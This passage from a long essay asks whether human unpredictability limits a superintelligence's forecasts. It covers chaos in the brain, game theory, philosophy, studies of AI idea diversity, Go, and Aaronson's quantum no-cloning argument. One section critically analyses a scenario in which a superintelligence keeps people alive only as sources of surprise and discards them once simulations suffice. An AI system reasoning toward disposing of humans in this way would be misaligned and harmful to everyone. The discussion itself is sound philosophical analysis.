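Choices about money were harder to predict. In games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interview and surveys did not make the simulations more accurate. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most.

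A simulation can also match a group's average answers without predicting how individuals would answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly reassigning simulated answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove any information about individuals. They rebuilt 12 behavioural studies using simulations of real people, each based on a long record of that person's earlier answers. The simulations could reproduce average effects but contained little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer records helped in some respects, but not reliably.

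*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality tests. Most people score near the middle, so a model that predicts an average score for everyone usually makes only small errors, but it misses whatever is unusual about each person. In many of the tests, the language models' predictions stayed close to the average.

### Averages, habits and single events

Predictions about whole populations are often much better than predictions about individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared predicted and actual answers to survey questions. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average error of 0.033, so changing about 3% of the simulated respondents' answers would have made the totals match. The totals can be this close even when the model is wrong about particular respondents.

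Averages are easier to predict than individuals because individual surprises tend to cancel out. If each of 1,000 customers independently has a 30% chance of buying an umbrella, the shop will usually sell between 271 and 329, even though nobody can say who will buy one. Surprises don't cancel out when the same cause affects everyone. A rumour that a bank is failing can send thousands of customers to withdraw their money on the same morning, and a forecast based on their usual habits would miss the rush.

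Habits are predictable because the same situations keep coming back. Three months of phone records contain about a dozen Monday mornings, and the next one will probably be similar. But a child drops out of school only once, and that may depend on a death, a move or a new friend. Lundberg and colleagues expect better forecasts when an earlier value of the same outcome is a good guide, or when the outcome is only a day or so away.

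This also helps distinguish a lack of data from a permanent barrier to prediction. If forecasts improve when the forecaster learns more, as they did when Park and colleagues added interviews, the earlier failures were at least partly due to missing data. A barrier is permanent only if forecasts would still fail with unlimited computing power and every measurement that physics allows, which no survey comes close to testing.

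There probably is such a barrier to predicting life events, and part of it lies outside the brain. Whether someone has a car accident on a particular morning next February may depend on whether the road is icy, which nobody can forecast months ahead. So even a person with a perfectly orderly brain would have a partly unpredictable life.

### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts argues in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, no intelligence could ever predict exactly what those parts of the brain will do.

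AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in the nervous system. Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. When a light flickers fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. At higher rates the pattern repeats only every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second the response becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

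The evidence for chaos in the whole human brain is weaker. Scalp recordings clearly show chaos during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, also describes chaos in the brain as still under debate.

The limit of one second is too precise. During a seizure, a forecast loses one binary digit of accuracy every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a forecast that started with 30 digits would lose them all in 9 to 15 seconds. In one network of guinea-pig neurons, a forecast loses a digit every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so all 30 would be gone in less than a third of a second. Nobody could predict the exact activity of either system an hour ahead.

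But the brain's exact activity is much more detailed than a person's behaviour. RIKEN reports on a computer model of a chaotic network that senses an object's position. Its neurons fire irregularly from moment to moment, but how often they fire over time gives a sensible estimate of the position. Real brains may average out much of their chaos in the same way. People gave the same answer in 79.5% of cases after two weeks, so their answers cannot simply have depended on chaos in their neurons. AI Impacts accepts that some parts of the brain aren't chaotic, and that some chaos has predictable averages.

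Probably no intelligence could therefore predict the exact firing of a brain's neurons. The same is plausible for evenly balanced choices, where a tiny fluctuation could decide the outcome. The tired shopper's choice between two identical tins of tomatoes may be one of these, but her decision to buy tomatoes probably isn't. Occasionally a balanced choice has large consequences, as when two people meet because one took the later train. It is still unclear how many important decisions are this finely balanced.

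AI Impacts also suggests that chaos would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, because it could not simulate someone exactly to find the words that work. Chaos may rule out an elaborate plan that depends on one remark having the right effect months later. But advertisers influence people without simulating anyone's brain, and chaos gives less protection in a conversation, where a persuader can watch how someone reacts and adjust.

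### Hiding from a forecaster

People can also make themselves harder to predict on purpose. A man having an affair may leave his phone at home so that the phone company's records place him there. The forecaster is then missing data, but collecting more may not help, because the man will adapt to whatever the forecaster starts to collect.

Financial markets work in a similar way. AI Impacts points out that if someone found a pattern in share prices, traders would exploit it until it disappeared. This can keep prices hard to predict even if no trader's brain is chaotic. A trader with much better methods than everyone else could still profit for a while, so how unpredictable prices are depends on how evenly matched the traders are.

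A more intelligent predictor could therefore overcome most attempts at concealment. The exception is someone who chooses by rolling a die out of sight. A superintelligence that couldn't observe the die or the result would guess right one time in six, like anyone else. People who try to be random without a die may be much easier to predict, if the regularities in Centaur's key-press data are typical.

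### MacKay's argument

The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that one kind of unpredictability would remain even if brains were as regular as clockwork. A forecaster who knows the complete state of a woman's brain might work out that she will order soup. If he tells her and she believes him, her new belief changes her brain. He based the forecast on her brain before that change, so it may no longer hold, and she may order salad instead.

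The forecaster could try to allow for this by finding a forecast that would come true if the diner believed it. Suppose "you will order soup" is such a forecast. She would be correct to believe it, but if she disbelieved it, her brain would be in a different state and she might order the salad, in which case she would have been correct to disbelieve it. MacKay concluded that there is no forecast of her choice that she would be mistaken to reject, so the choice is still open from her point of view.

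If a diner has firmly decided to order something other than what a forecaster predicts, and is able to do so, every forecast he announces will be wrong. Contrary, the program in Turing's proof, makes Checker's answer wrong in the same way. Greater intelligence would not help the forecaster, because the barrier is a permanent one of logic rather than a lack of knowledge.

People who hear a forecast of their own behavior can sometimes defy it, but this limit on prediction is narrow. A forecaster can write down that a diner will order salad, seal the note in an envelope and be right every time, provided that the diner doesn't find out what it says. Many announced forecasts come true too, because people often don't want to defy them or can't. Someone who hears that she will fall asleep before morning probably will, however hard she tries to stay awake.

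A machine can also defy a forecast. An engineer could easily build a lamp that turns on whenever someone types "off" and turns off whenever someone types "on". Any forecast typed into the lamp will be wrong, but its behaviour is completely determined, and anyone who knows what has been typed can predict it. It is therefore doubtful that MacKay's argument shows that people are free in any deeper sense. The forecast in the envelope was true, even if the woman could not have used it to decide what to order.

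Defiance can make someone easier to control. If a child always does the opposite of what her parent says she will do, the parent can get her to choose vanilla by saying she will choose chocolate.

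## Whether unpredictability is worth having

People are easy to exploit when an opponent knows the rule they follow, like the child who always defies her parent. The game of matching pennies shows how much they can lose. Ann and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins together. Ann wins a pound from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a pound from Ann if they differ.

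Suppose Ben shows heads with probability p. If Ann shows heads, she wins a pound with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so her average gain is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

In matching pennies, Ann wins £1 from Ben if their coins match and pays him £1 if they differ. If Ben shows heads with probability p, Ann wins an average of 2p − 1 pounds a round by showing heads and 1 − 2p by showing tails. If he shows heads 60% of the time, she can win an average of 20 pence a round by always showing heads. If he favours tails, she can profit by always showing tails. She can profit unless p is one half, and Ben can likewise profit unless she shows heads half the time. The game's only equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, is for both to show heads half the time.

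To protect himself, Ben has to show heads half the time and make each choice independent of the earlier ones. If he just alternates, Ann will soon notice. Tossing a fair coin out of Ann's sight meets both requirements, and Ben will then break even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. But he won't come out ahead, because he can't take advantage of the other player's habits while letting a coin choose for him.

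More randomness isn't always better. Suppose Ann wins three pounds instead of one when both coins show heads. If Ben shows heads with probability p, Ann gains an average of 4p − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2p by showing tails. These are equal when p is one third, so Ben should show heads a third of the time, which limits his average loss to 33 pence a round. If he tossed a fair coin, Ann could win an average of a pound a round by always showing heads. If both players won a pound whenever the coins matched, each would want to be as predictable as possible, like friends trying to find each other in a crowd. Unpredictability helps mainly against people whose interests conflict with one's own.

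### The gains from trying different things

Even without an opponent, people can gain by departing from their habits. Suppose a visitor to a small town will eat out ten times. She knows one restaurant, which she rates 7 out of 10. The only other one is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, so its expected rating is 6.5. For a single dinner, she should choose the restaurant she knows. Over ten dinners, always going there gives her 70 points. If she tries the other one first and then sticks with the better of the two, she gets either 67 or 90 points, an average of 78.5.

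Groups gain even more from trying different things. Suppose ten teams are looking for a cure, and each method they could use has a 20% chance of working. If all ten use the same method, the chance of a cure is still 20%. If they use ten unrelated methods, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about new products. A company can discard its bad ideas, so its success depends on its best one, and ideas that vary widely in quality are more likely to include an excellent one.

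The benefit comes from the group's variety and doesn't require surprise. A funding agency that assigned a different method to each team would get the full benefit while knowing exactly what every team would do.

### The dice objection

A die costs almost nothing and supplies all the unpredictability needed to play matching pennies. *FlyAI* (2024) proposes feeding a living fly's responses into an AI system's decisions, on the grounds that a less predictable system is safer. Sanctus (2025), in *Imperfection as a Constitutive Property of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that designers should deliberately give AI systems some human-like unpredictability. If a die, a fly or a design choice can provide as much unpredictability as anyone wants, unpredictability alone cannot be what is irreplaceable about people.

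Ada Lovelace, who wrote the first computer program, held that machines could never originate anything. According to the philosopher Steven Hales, in Quillette's *AI and the Transformation of the Human Spirit*, Alan Turing replied in 1950 that computers often surprised him, so if originality meant unpredictability, they had it. Turing admitted that they surprised him largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect.

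Someone might reply that people value a surprise because it comes from a particular person, just as they value a wedding ring for its history. A friend's unexpected joke delights us in a way that a roll of a die never could. But if she replaced the joke with random words, she would be harder to predict and much worse company. We enjoy her wit and what it shows about her, and we may value her reliable kindness even more.

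A reader commenting on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella* mentions the philosopher Alan Watts's warning that we should limit how far we inquire into the brain of someone we love, because a person we could predict perfectly would start to seem like a robot. That may be good advice, but it concerns what the lover knows, since the loved one would be the same person either way.

### A test for the deeper accounts

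Several writers have defended unpredictability for reasons unrelated to winning games or finding cures. A thought experiment can help identify what they value. Before a nurse named Nora makes any choice, a perfect forecaster writes it in a notebook. Nora chooses freely, for her own reasons. Nobody interferes with her, and nobody but the forecaster opens the notebook. If she still has what a writer cares about, that writer values something other than unpredictability.

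Some people will reject the example because they think nobody can foresee a truly free choice. But then they value freedom itself, and unpredictability only as a sign of it.

### The Underground Man

Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) is the classic protest against predictability. Its narrator, a bitter former civil servant, argues against reformers who believe that people behave badly only because they don't understand their own interests. The reformers expect science to one day list all human actions in something like a table of logarithms, after which everyone will act sensibly. The narrator answers that people will do harmful and stupid things just to prove they are not piano keys. If scientists could calculate that too, he says, a man would deliberately go mad to have his own way.

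This escalation doesn't work, because a perfect forecaster would have written the madness in the notebook as well. Acting against one's interests also doesn't show that one's choices have no explanation. The narrator says that wanting things freely is the most important advantage, and that the reformers left it off their list. So he has a reason to act out of spite, and anyone who knows that reason can predict that he will.

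The Underground Man wants his choices to be his own, and Nora's choices are her own. He would be right to object if the reformers used their table to arrange his life, but he would then be objecting to being managed. Dostoevsky doesn't present him as a model either. He is lonely, and his defiance mostly hurts him.

### Mill on eccentricity

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gives a more practical defence of unusual people. Nobody knows the best way to live, and a way of life that suits one person may stifle another. Society therefore needs what Mill calls "experiments of living", from which everyone can learn. He praises eccentricity because it weakens the hold of custom. He also argues that people develop judgement and self-control by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them, and that someone who merely follows custom gets no practice.

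The argument about practice applies fully to Nora, because she weighs her options and learns from her mistakes whatever the notebook contains. The argument about experiments depends on who has seen the forecast. If Nora gives up nursing to keep goats, her neighbours learn from the result because they haven't read the notebook, but the forecaster learns nothing. If a superintelligence could reliably tell everyone how each way of life would turn out for them, people would learn much less from these experiments, though they would still need to make choices to develop their judgement.

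Mill values variety and well-developed judgement. A village of 500 eccentrics, each repeating a different odd habit every day, would be very predictable, but he could still approve of it.

### Arendt on new beginnings

The political theorist Hannah Arendt comes closest to valuing unpredictability itself. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she argues that every birth brings someone into the world who can start something new, which nobody could have predicted from what came before. She calls this capacity natality. But she also regards unpredictability as a burden. Other people react to what we do, and still others react to them, so nobody can control where an action leads. Her remedy is the promise, which makes the future a little more certain without taking away anyone's freedom.

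Suppose Nora opens a night clinic in a town that has never had one. Even though the forecaster predicted it in the notebook, the clinic is new to the town, exists because of her, and shows people what sort of person she is. A strict reader of Arendt could insist that a beginning must be unexpected to everyone, and that since the forecaster always expects what Nora does, she never begins anything. But it is hard to say what she or her patients would lose.

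### A right not to be predicted

Several recent writers want the law to protect people from prediction. Hildebrandt argues in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* that privacy should cover what nobody can calculate about a person. WACC's *Temporal selves under siege* proposes a "right to becoming" to protect people's capacity to shape who they are. The ethicist Evelyne Tauchnitz argues in a 2025 essay that people can be morally responsible only if they are free to choose otherwise, which includes being free to make mistakes.

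The philosopher Carissa Véliz connects prediction with power. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, Véliz (2026) points out that early humans found it easier to hunt other animals because they could foresee what the animals would do. In an earlier essay for Wired, as reported by NAB Amplify, she argued that respecting people includes recognising that they can change. If we decide what someone's future will be and treat them accordingly, we deny them the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

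Nora loses none of this while the notebook stays shut. Suppose her bank reads in it that she will struggle to repay a £10,000 loan, and charges her 20% interest instead of 8%. That adds £1,200 a year to her costs and makes her more likely to fail to repay. *The Prediction Society* (2025), by the law scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove, examines forecasts of this kind. According to a Jotwell review of the article, companies and governments can help create the future they predict, and this takes power away from the people the predictions are about.

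The harm comes from what the bank does with the forecast. If the forecast had been wrong, and Nora would have repaid an ordinary loan, the higher rate would have hurt her just as much. The bank would have failed to predict her, so being unpredictable would not have protected her.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends the opposing view that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. On this view, a pharmacist who guesses from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant does not wrong her. Even if that is correct, the pharmacist may have a duty not to tell the customer's employer.

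The hardest case is a notebook of predictions about Nora that nobody has opened but someone could open at any time. That person would have power over Nora, and if she knew about the notebook, she might start avoiding choices that would look bad. This power is a good reason to limit who may make detailed forecasts about people, even before anyone misuses them. But the same reason would apply to a file of Nora's past secrets, which contains no predictions.

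A different problem would arise if Nora read the notebook herself. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes asking whether someone will lose a game from asking whether to lose it. Anyone can ask the first question, but only the player can settle the second, by weighing reasons for and against. A forecast answers only the first question, so if Nora read that she would take a job in Leeds and simply waited for it to happen, she would have stopped making the decision. Not treating forecasts as instructions may therefore be enough to protect her ability to choose.

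### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, doubts that unpredictability has anything to do with what makes people special. In a comment on the blog post about Aaronson's podcast, she says she uses her knowledge of the world to find the plan that best serves her goals, so someone who knew her reasons could largely predict what she does. She argues that someone who chose completely arbitrarily would not be an agent in any meaningful sense.

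Aaronson replied that human choices can be neither fully determined by known reasons nor arbitrary. Often there are good reasons for each of two options, just as a language model may give each of two possible next words a probability of more than 30%. Once someone has chosen, the choice may seem to follow from their character, but nobody could have identified the relevant part of their character beforehand, and the act of choosing may even have created it. Kosoy answered that if much of human choice follows from reasons, it is unclear why being special should require unpredictability.

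Aaronson's reply shows that a reasonable choice can be unpredictable, but not that being unpredictable makes it any better. Suppose a woman is choosing between two equally attractive jobs, and none of her friends can guess which she will take. If she then learns that one employer is about to go bankrupt, her choice becomes easy to predict, and it is a better-informed choice than before. (Aaronson also has a separate argument, that people are special partly because nobody can copy their minds.)

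Another commenter disagreed with Kosoy, arguing that being unpredictable is often the best strategy when dealing with other people. That is true in matching pennies, but it is consistent with her view. Ben tosses a coin because he has worked out that this is the best plan, and anyone who understands the game can predict that he will toss it.

### Sameness in what machines write

If unpredictability matters mainly because it produces variety, could machines supply that variety instead? An early experiment suggested that they might reduce it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask the language model GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

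Access to five AI ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories by people with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among people who worked alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but readers get less variety. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment is better evidence about how such a dilemma can arise than about what current models do.

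*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' answers are when a request has many good answers. The researchers gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the highest possible score. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

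Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these results and found that two answers can score above 0.8 for similarity even when they express different ideas. For example, one answer may call time a river and another may call it a thief, but both are short metaphors about time. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. So there was real repetition, but much of the measured similarity may have come from answering the same question.

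The original study also had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so models that do so might be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

They don't deny that the models were repetitive. The river appeared in 90% of the original answers they re-examined and in 80.5% of new answers from 15 more recent models. But when they asked the newer models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

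### Comparisons with human variety

*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) compares the variety of answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the variety of people's answers. The tasks were writing very short stories, inventing slogans for a smartphone, and thinking of unusual uses for objects such as a shoe. Each model's score is the variety of its answers divided by the variety of people's answers, so a score of 1 means the two are equally varied.

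All nine scores were below 1, and the lowest was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans. When Azad and Baten asked the models to write as people with 32 different personality profiles, eight of the nine scores rose, and GPT-5.4's slogan score rose to about 0.93. The scores also depended on how Azad and Baten measured variety. When they sorted the uses for objects by the underlying idea and ignored the wording, the three models scored between 0.72 and 0.94 even without the profiles.

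Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas for products that would cost college students less than $50. They scored the variety of each set as 1 minus the average similarity between its ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, with their ideas pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, writing as randomly generated characters | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
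| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with a random Shakespeare sonnet in each request | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea at a time in separate conversations | 0.452 |

With ordinary instructions, no single model matched the students, but the difference between the students and the pooled models was small enough to be due to chance. The bottom row shows why a million copies of one model may add little variety. Copies that can't see one another's answers tend to give the same one. The sonnets helped less than the invented characters, which suggests that randomness is most useful when it relates to the task. A night-shift nurse and a student athlete have different needs, so they would buy different things, but a sonnet has little to do with what people buy.

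The students' extra variety was also not clearly worth having. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be among the 10% that potential customers most wanted to buy. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it. But students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were both unusual and appealing, so a company that used only GPT-4 would have missed some good ones.

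*IDEAFix* (2026) found that clever instructions made individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas still resembled one another. Even so, these studies don't suggest a universal limit on the variety machines can produce. Most of the gap closed when researchers pooled several models or gave one model different characters to play, and all the models they tested are less capable than the best ones now. A superintelligence could probably produce varied ideas if it tried. The more realistic worry is that people will all consult the same few systems without asking for variety.

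### What happened to human Go players

Machines can also make people more inventive. In March 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and by 2017 players could train with superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one such program to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves barely changed over the first 66 years, then rose sharply after the programs arrived.

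The players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. This move should come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. New moves became better too. Before the programs, their quality scores averaged 0.61 points lower than those of other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

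Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves also improved later in the game, when the position on the board is almost always new and memorising is impractical. *Computers and chess masters* describes further evidence from players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

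Other studies of Go are less encouraging. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a superhuman program much more often since 2017 than before. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the openings of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The programs' effect on openings was modest and short-lived, and the variety of openings has recently declined. The programs may not have caused this decline, because it accompanied a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones.

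These findings are compatible because novelty and variety are different. If every player abandons ten old openings for the same new one, novelty rises but variety falls. Shin and colleagues compared players with those of the past, whereas Beheim compared them with one another. Superhuman programs seem to have freed Go players from some old habits, but that doesn't guarantee players will keep developing differently from one another.

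Something similar may be happening in art. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that people who used AI to make images contributed more new ideas than those who didn't. A small group of users supplied most of these ideas at first, but a wider range of people contributed once free tools became available.

### Would a superintelligence want people around for their surprises?

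The blogger damianreloaded101 argues in *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* that human unpredictability could be useful to a machine. Any system that predicts the world must rely on a simplified model of it, and every simplified model has errors. A superintelligence would want to find those errors, and it could do so by noticing when people do things it doesn't expect. Data generated from its own model would be less useful because it would contain the same errors. The superintelligence would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, even if it cared nothing for them.

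The argument is partly right, because scientists also learn most from observations that don't fit their theories. But when people behave unexpectedly, a superintelligence would mainly learn about people, and it would no longer need to predict them if it got rid of everyone. Telescopes and laboratory experiments are usually better sources of surprise about the rest of the world.

The system would not need many people either. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate most percentages to within about three points, and a few million people would cover even very rare kinds of behaviour. The system would also have no reason to treat them well, and it might deliberately put them in strange or frightening situations if people behave most surprisingly in those.

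As damianreloaded101 recognises, the argument assumes that simulating people accurately is impossible or would take too many resources. Chaos may prevent anyone from copying the exact activity of a particular brain, but a superintelligence could learn just as much from simulated people who resembled no real person, as long as their behaviour was as varied as real people's.

A simulation can surprise even the system that built it, because detailed rules can produce results that nobody foresaw, as they do in weather simulations every day. If a superintelligence understood brain cells well enough to simulate whole brains, the simulated people could reveal errors in its broader theories of human behaviour. It might keep some real people for a while to check that the simulations were accurate. Once it had confirmed this, and running the simulations took fewer resources than looking after the people,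 human unpredictability would no longer give it a reason to keep them.

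## Whether people can be copied or replaced

A superintelligence that could simulate many kinds of lifelike strangers might still be unable to copy any particular person. Aaronson bases a defence of human specialness on that possibility. Relatedly, some philosophers argue, without appealing to physics, that a person or thing can be worth keeping even when an exact copy, or something better, is available.

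### One chance

Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, supposes that AI learns to do almost everything as well as people can, and asks what would still be special about us. His answer has six steps:

1. Anyone can run a digital AI system again from the same starting point and get a different result of about the same quality.
2. No single work therefore commits the system to anything.
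3. Nobody can rewind a person. People live once, so what they choose to make is a commitment.
4. This difference will last only if nobody can ever copy people or restore them from backups.
5. If a person's identity depends on quantum details of the brain, the laws of physics forbid such copying.
6. Those details would also leave Knightian uncertainty about the person's choices, which nobody could remove without measurements that changed the person.

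People would then be unique in a way that no digital AI is, however capable it became.

The first two steps come partly from Aaronson's own experience. He has never wanted to frame a picture he made with AI, because he could refresh the page and get a thousand others as good. He also imagines an AI that writes 5,000 new songs in the style of the Beatles. He thinks part of the Beatles' achievement was getting a whole civilisation to like what they had chosen to do. He doubts that people would follow an AI in one direction if they could see that it might as easily have taken a thousand others. He admits that this is unfair to the AI, which might pass for a genius if nobody saw its other attempts.

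The second step applies better to what an AI writes than to actions it takes in the world. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, restarting the agent doesn't reverse the payment. An owner could also make an AI's poem a one-off by deleting the model afterwards. Aaronson is describing how people mostly use AI now, and they could use it differently.

It is also unclear why having only one chance should make what someone does more valuable. Nobody can rewind a bored man's doodle either, and that doesn't make the doodle more valuable. In *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, Aaronson lists the inability to be copied or reset among our "tragic limits", which people will "strategically redefine as our last strengths". He is candid about the redefinition, but a limit doesn't become a strength just because it is the only difference left between people and AI.

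### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

An ordinary bit, the unit of information in a digital computer, is either 0 or 1, and anyone who can read it can copy it. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of the two, written

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩.

The numbers α and β determine the probability of each result when someone measures the qubit. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the result is 0 with probability 0.6², or 36%, and 1 with probability 0.8², or 64%. The measurement gives only one of these results and leaves the qubit in the matching state, so nobody can then find out what α and β were.

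The no-cloning theorem says that no machine can take a qubit in an unknown state and turn out two qubits in that state. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives a short proof. It relies on the fact that quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a machine's effect on a combination is the sum of its effects on the parts. A copier has to turn a 0 into two 0s and a 1 into two 1s. Given the combination above, it must therefore produce

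α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two independent copies would instead be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

The machine's two qubits match two true copies only if α or β is zero, meaning the original qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, measurements of two true copies would differ 46% of the time, while measurements of the machine's two qubits would never differ.

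The theorem has exceptions that matter for the argument about people. Someone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare another like it. Imperfect copies are also possible. The best copier that works equally well on every qubit produces two copies that each score 5/6 on a standard measure of similarity to the original, where 1 is perfect.

Physicists can also move a quantum state without copying it. In quantum teleportation, the sender and receiver start with a pair of linked particles for each qubit. The sender makes a measurement that destroys the original state, then transmits the result as an ordinary message, which the receiver uses to recreate the state. In an old puzzle, a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a duplicate on Mars, which raises the question of whether someone should then kill the traveller who is still on Earth. Aaronson points out that if people's identities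 depended on unknown quantum states, this question would never come up, because sending the traveller would unavoidably destroy the original.

### Does the theorem apply to brains?

A computer chip contains many moving electrons, but only the 0s and 1s matter to the program, so copying those copies the program. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a similar "clean digital abstraction layer". If neurons and their connections hold everything relevant to memory and thought, and the finer details only add noise with known probabilities, a good enough scanner could copy a person. If not, any scanner would either miss something important or disturb it. Aaronson thinks nobody yet knows which is true.

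The claim about Knightian uncertainty needs more than this, because physics gives exact probabilities for ordinary quantum events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Aaronson sees no freedom in a choice that follows known odds, so he looks for quantum states to which nobody could attach probabilities. His candidates are "freebits", qubits whose states go back to the beginning of the universe without passing through any larger object that someone could have examined to work them out. Light from a laser doesn't qualify, because a forecaster could inspect the laser. A freebit carried by a particle of light might shift a few molecules in a nerve cell, making the cell fire and affecting a decision.

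The origin of such freebits is unclear. Faint radiation left over from the early universe constantly reaches us, but it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and Aaronson has no account of how a freebit would have survived until then. He also wonders whether someone deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would lose their freedom while they were there.

He calls himself sceptical of the freebit picture, and argues only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. It would fail if people turned out to be as predictable as comets, or if quantum events took a year rather than, say, ten seconds to affect a decision. He doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, or that unpredictability is enough for free will. He also warns that the puzzles copying would create are not evidence that copying is impossible.

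Another problem with the fifth step is that people survive a lot of microscopic change. In the comments on his talk, Aaronson agrees that the heat of a lava lamp beside your head would not turn you into someone else. A reader called Signer replies that a copy accurate to within the same margin should then count as you too. Aaronson compares people to Stradivarius violins, which can survive a scratch even if nobody can build a new one with the same sound.

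That answers part of the objection, because a violin may survive a change to a few of its atoms but not a wrong guess about all of them. But Aaronson also thinks that any quantum effects in the brain are almost certainly short-lived. If so, the quantum details of a woman's brain last Tuesday are gone, while her memories and character remain. They are probably stored in something sturdier, which a scanner might be able to read. The no-cloning theorem may stop anyone from predicting her next finely balanced choice, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that nobody could copy who she is.

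### Teaching AI to defer to minds that cannot be copied

Aaronson ends his talk with a proposal for AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had suggested building powerful AI only on noisy analog hardware, so that a dangerous system could not easily copy itself. Aaronson doubts that companies would give up the convenience of digital AI. He suggests training AI systems in a "new religion" instead, though he isn't sure it would help. These systems would look for intelligent and creative beings that nobody can cleanly copy or back up. They would not destroy or enslave these beings, or digitize them against their will, and would defer to their wishes whenever possible. Governments would require this training until someone found another way to make AI safe.

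The moral idea behind this is in Aaronson's 2013 essay. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner, and considers it worse the more valuable and harder to replace they are. This principle would explain why it is wrong to murder someone, hunt a species to extinction or burn a great library. It also avoids the question of which beings are conscious.

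But the fact that people are irreplaceable supports only half of Aaronson's proposal, because it is a reason to preserve them, not to obey them. A toddler has only one life, and his parents still rightly overrule him when he wants to play on the road. To justify deference, Aaronson would need a further reason, such as people's right to run their own lives, and that right would seem to hold whether or not anyone could copy them.

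Four cases test the rest of the idea.

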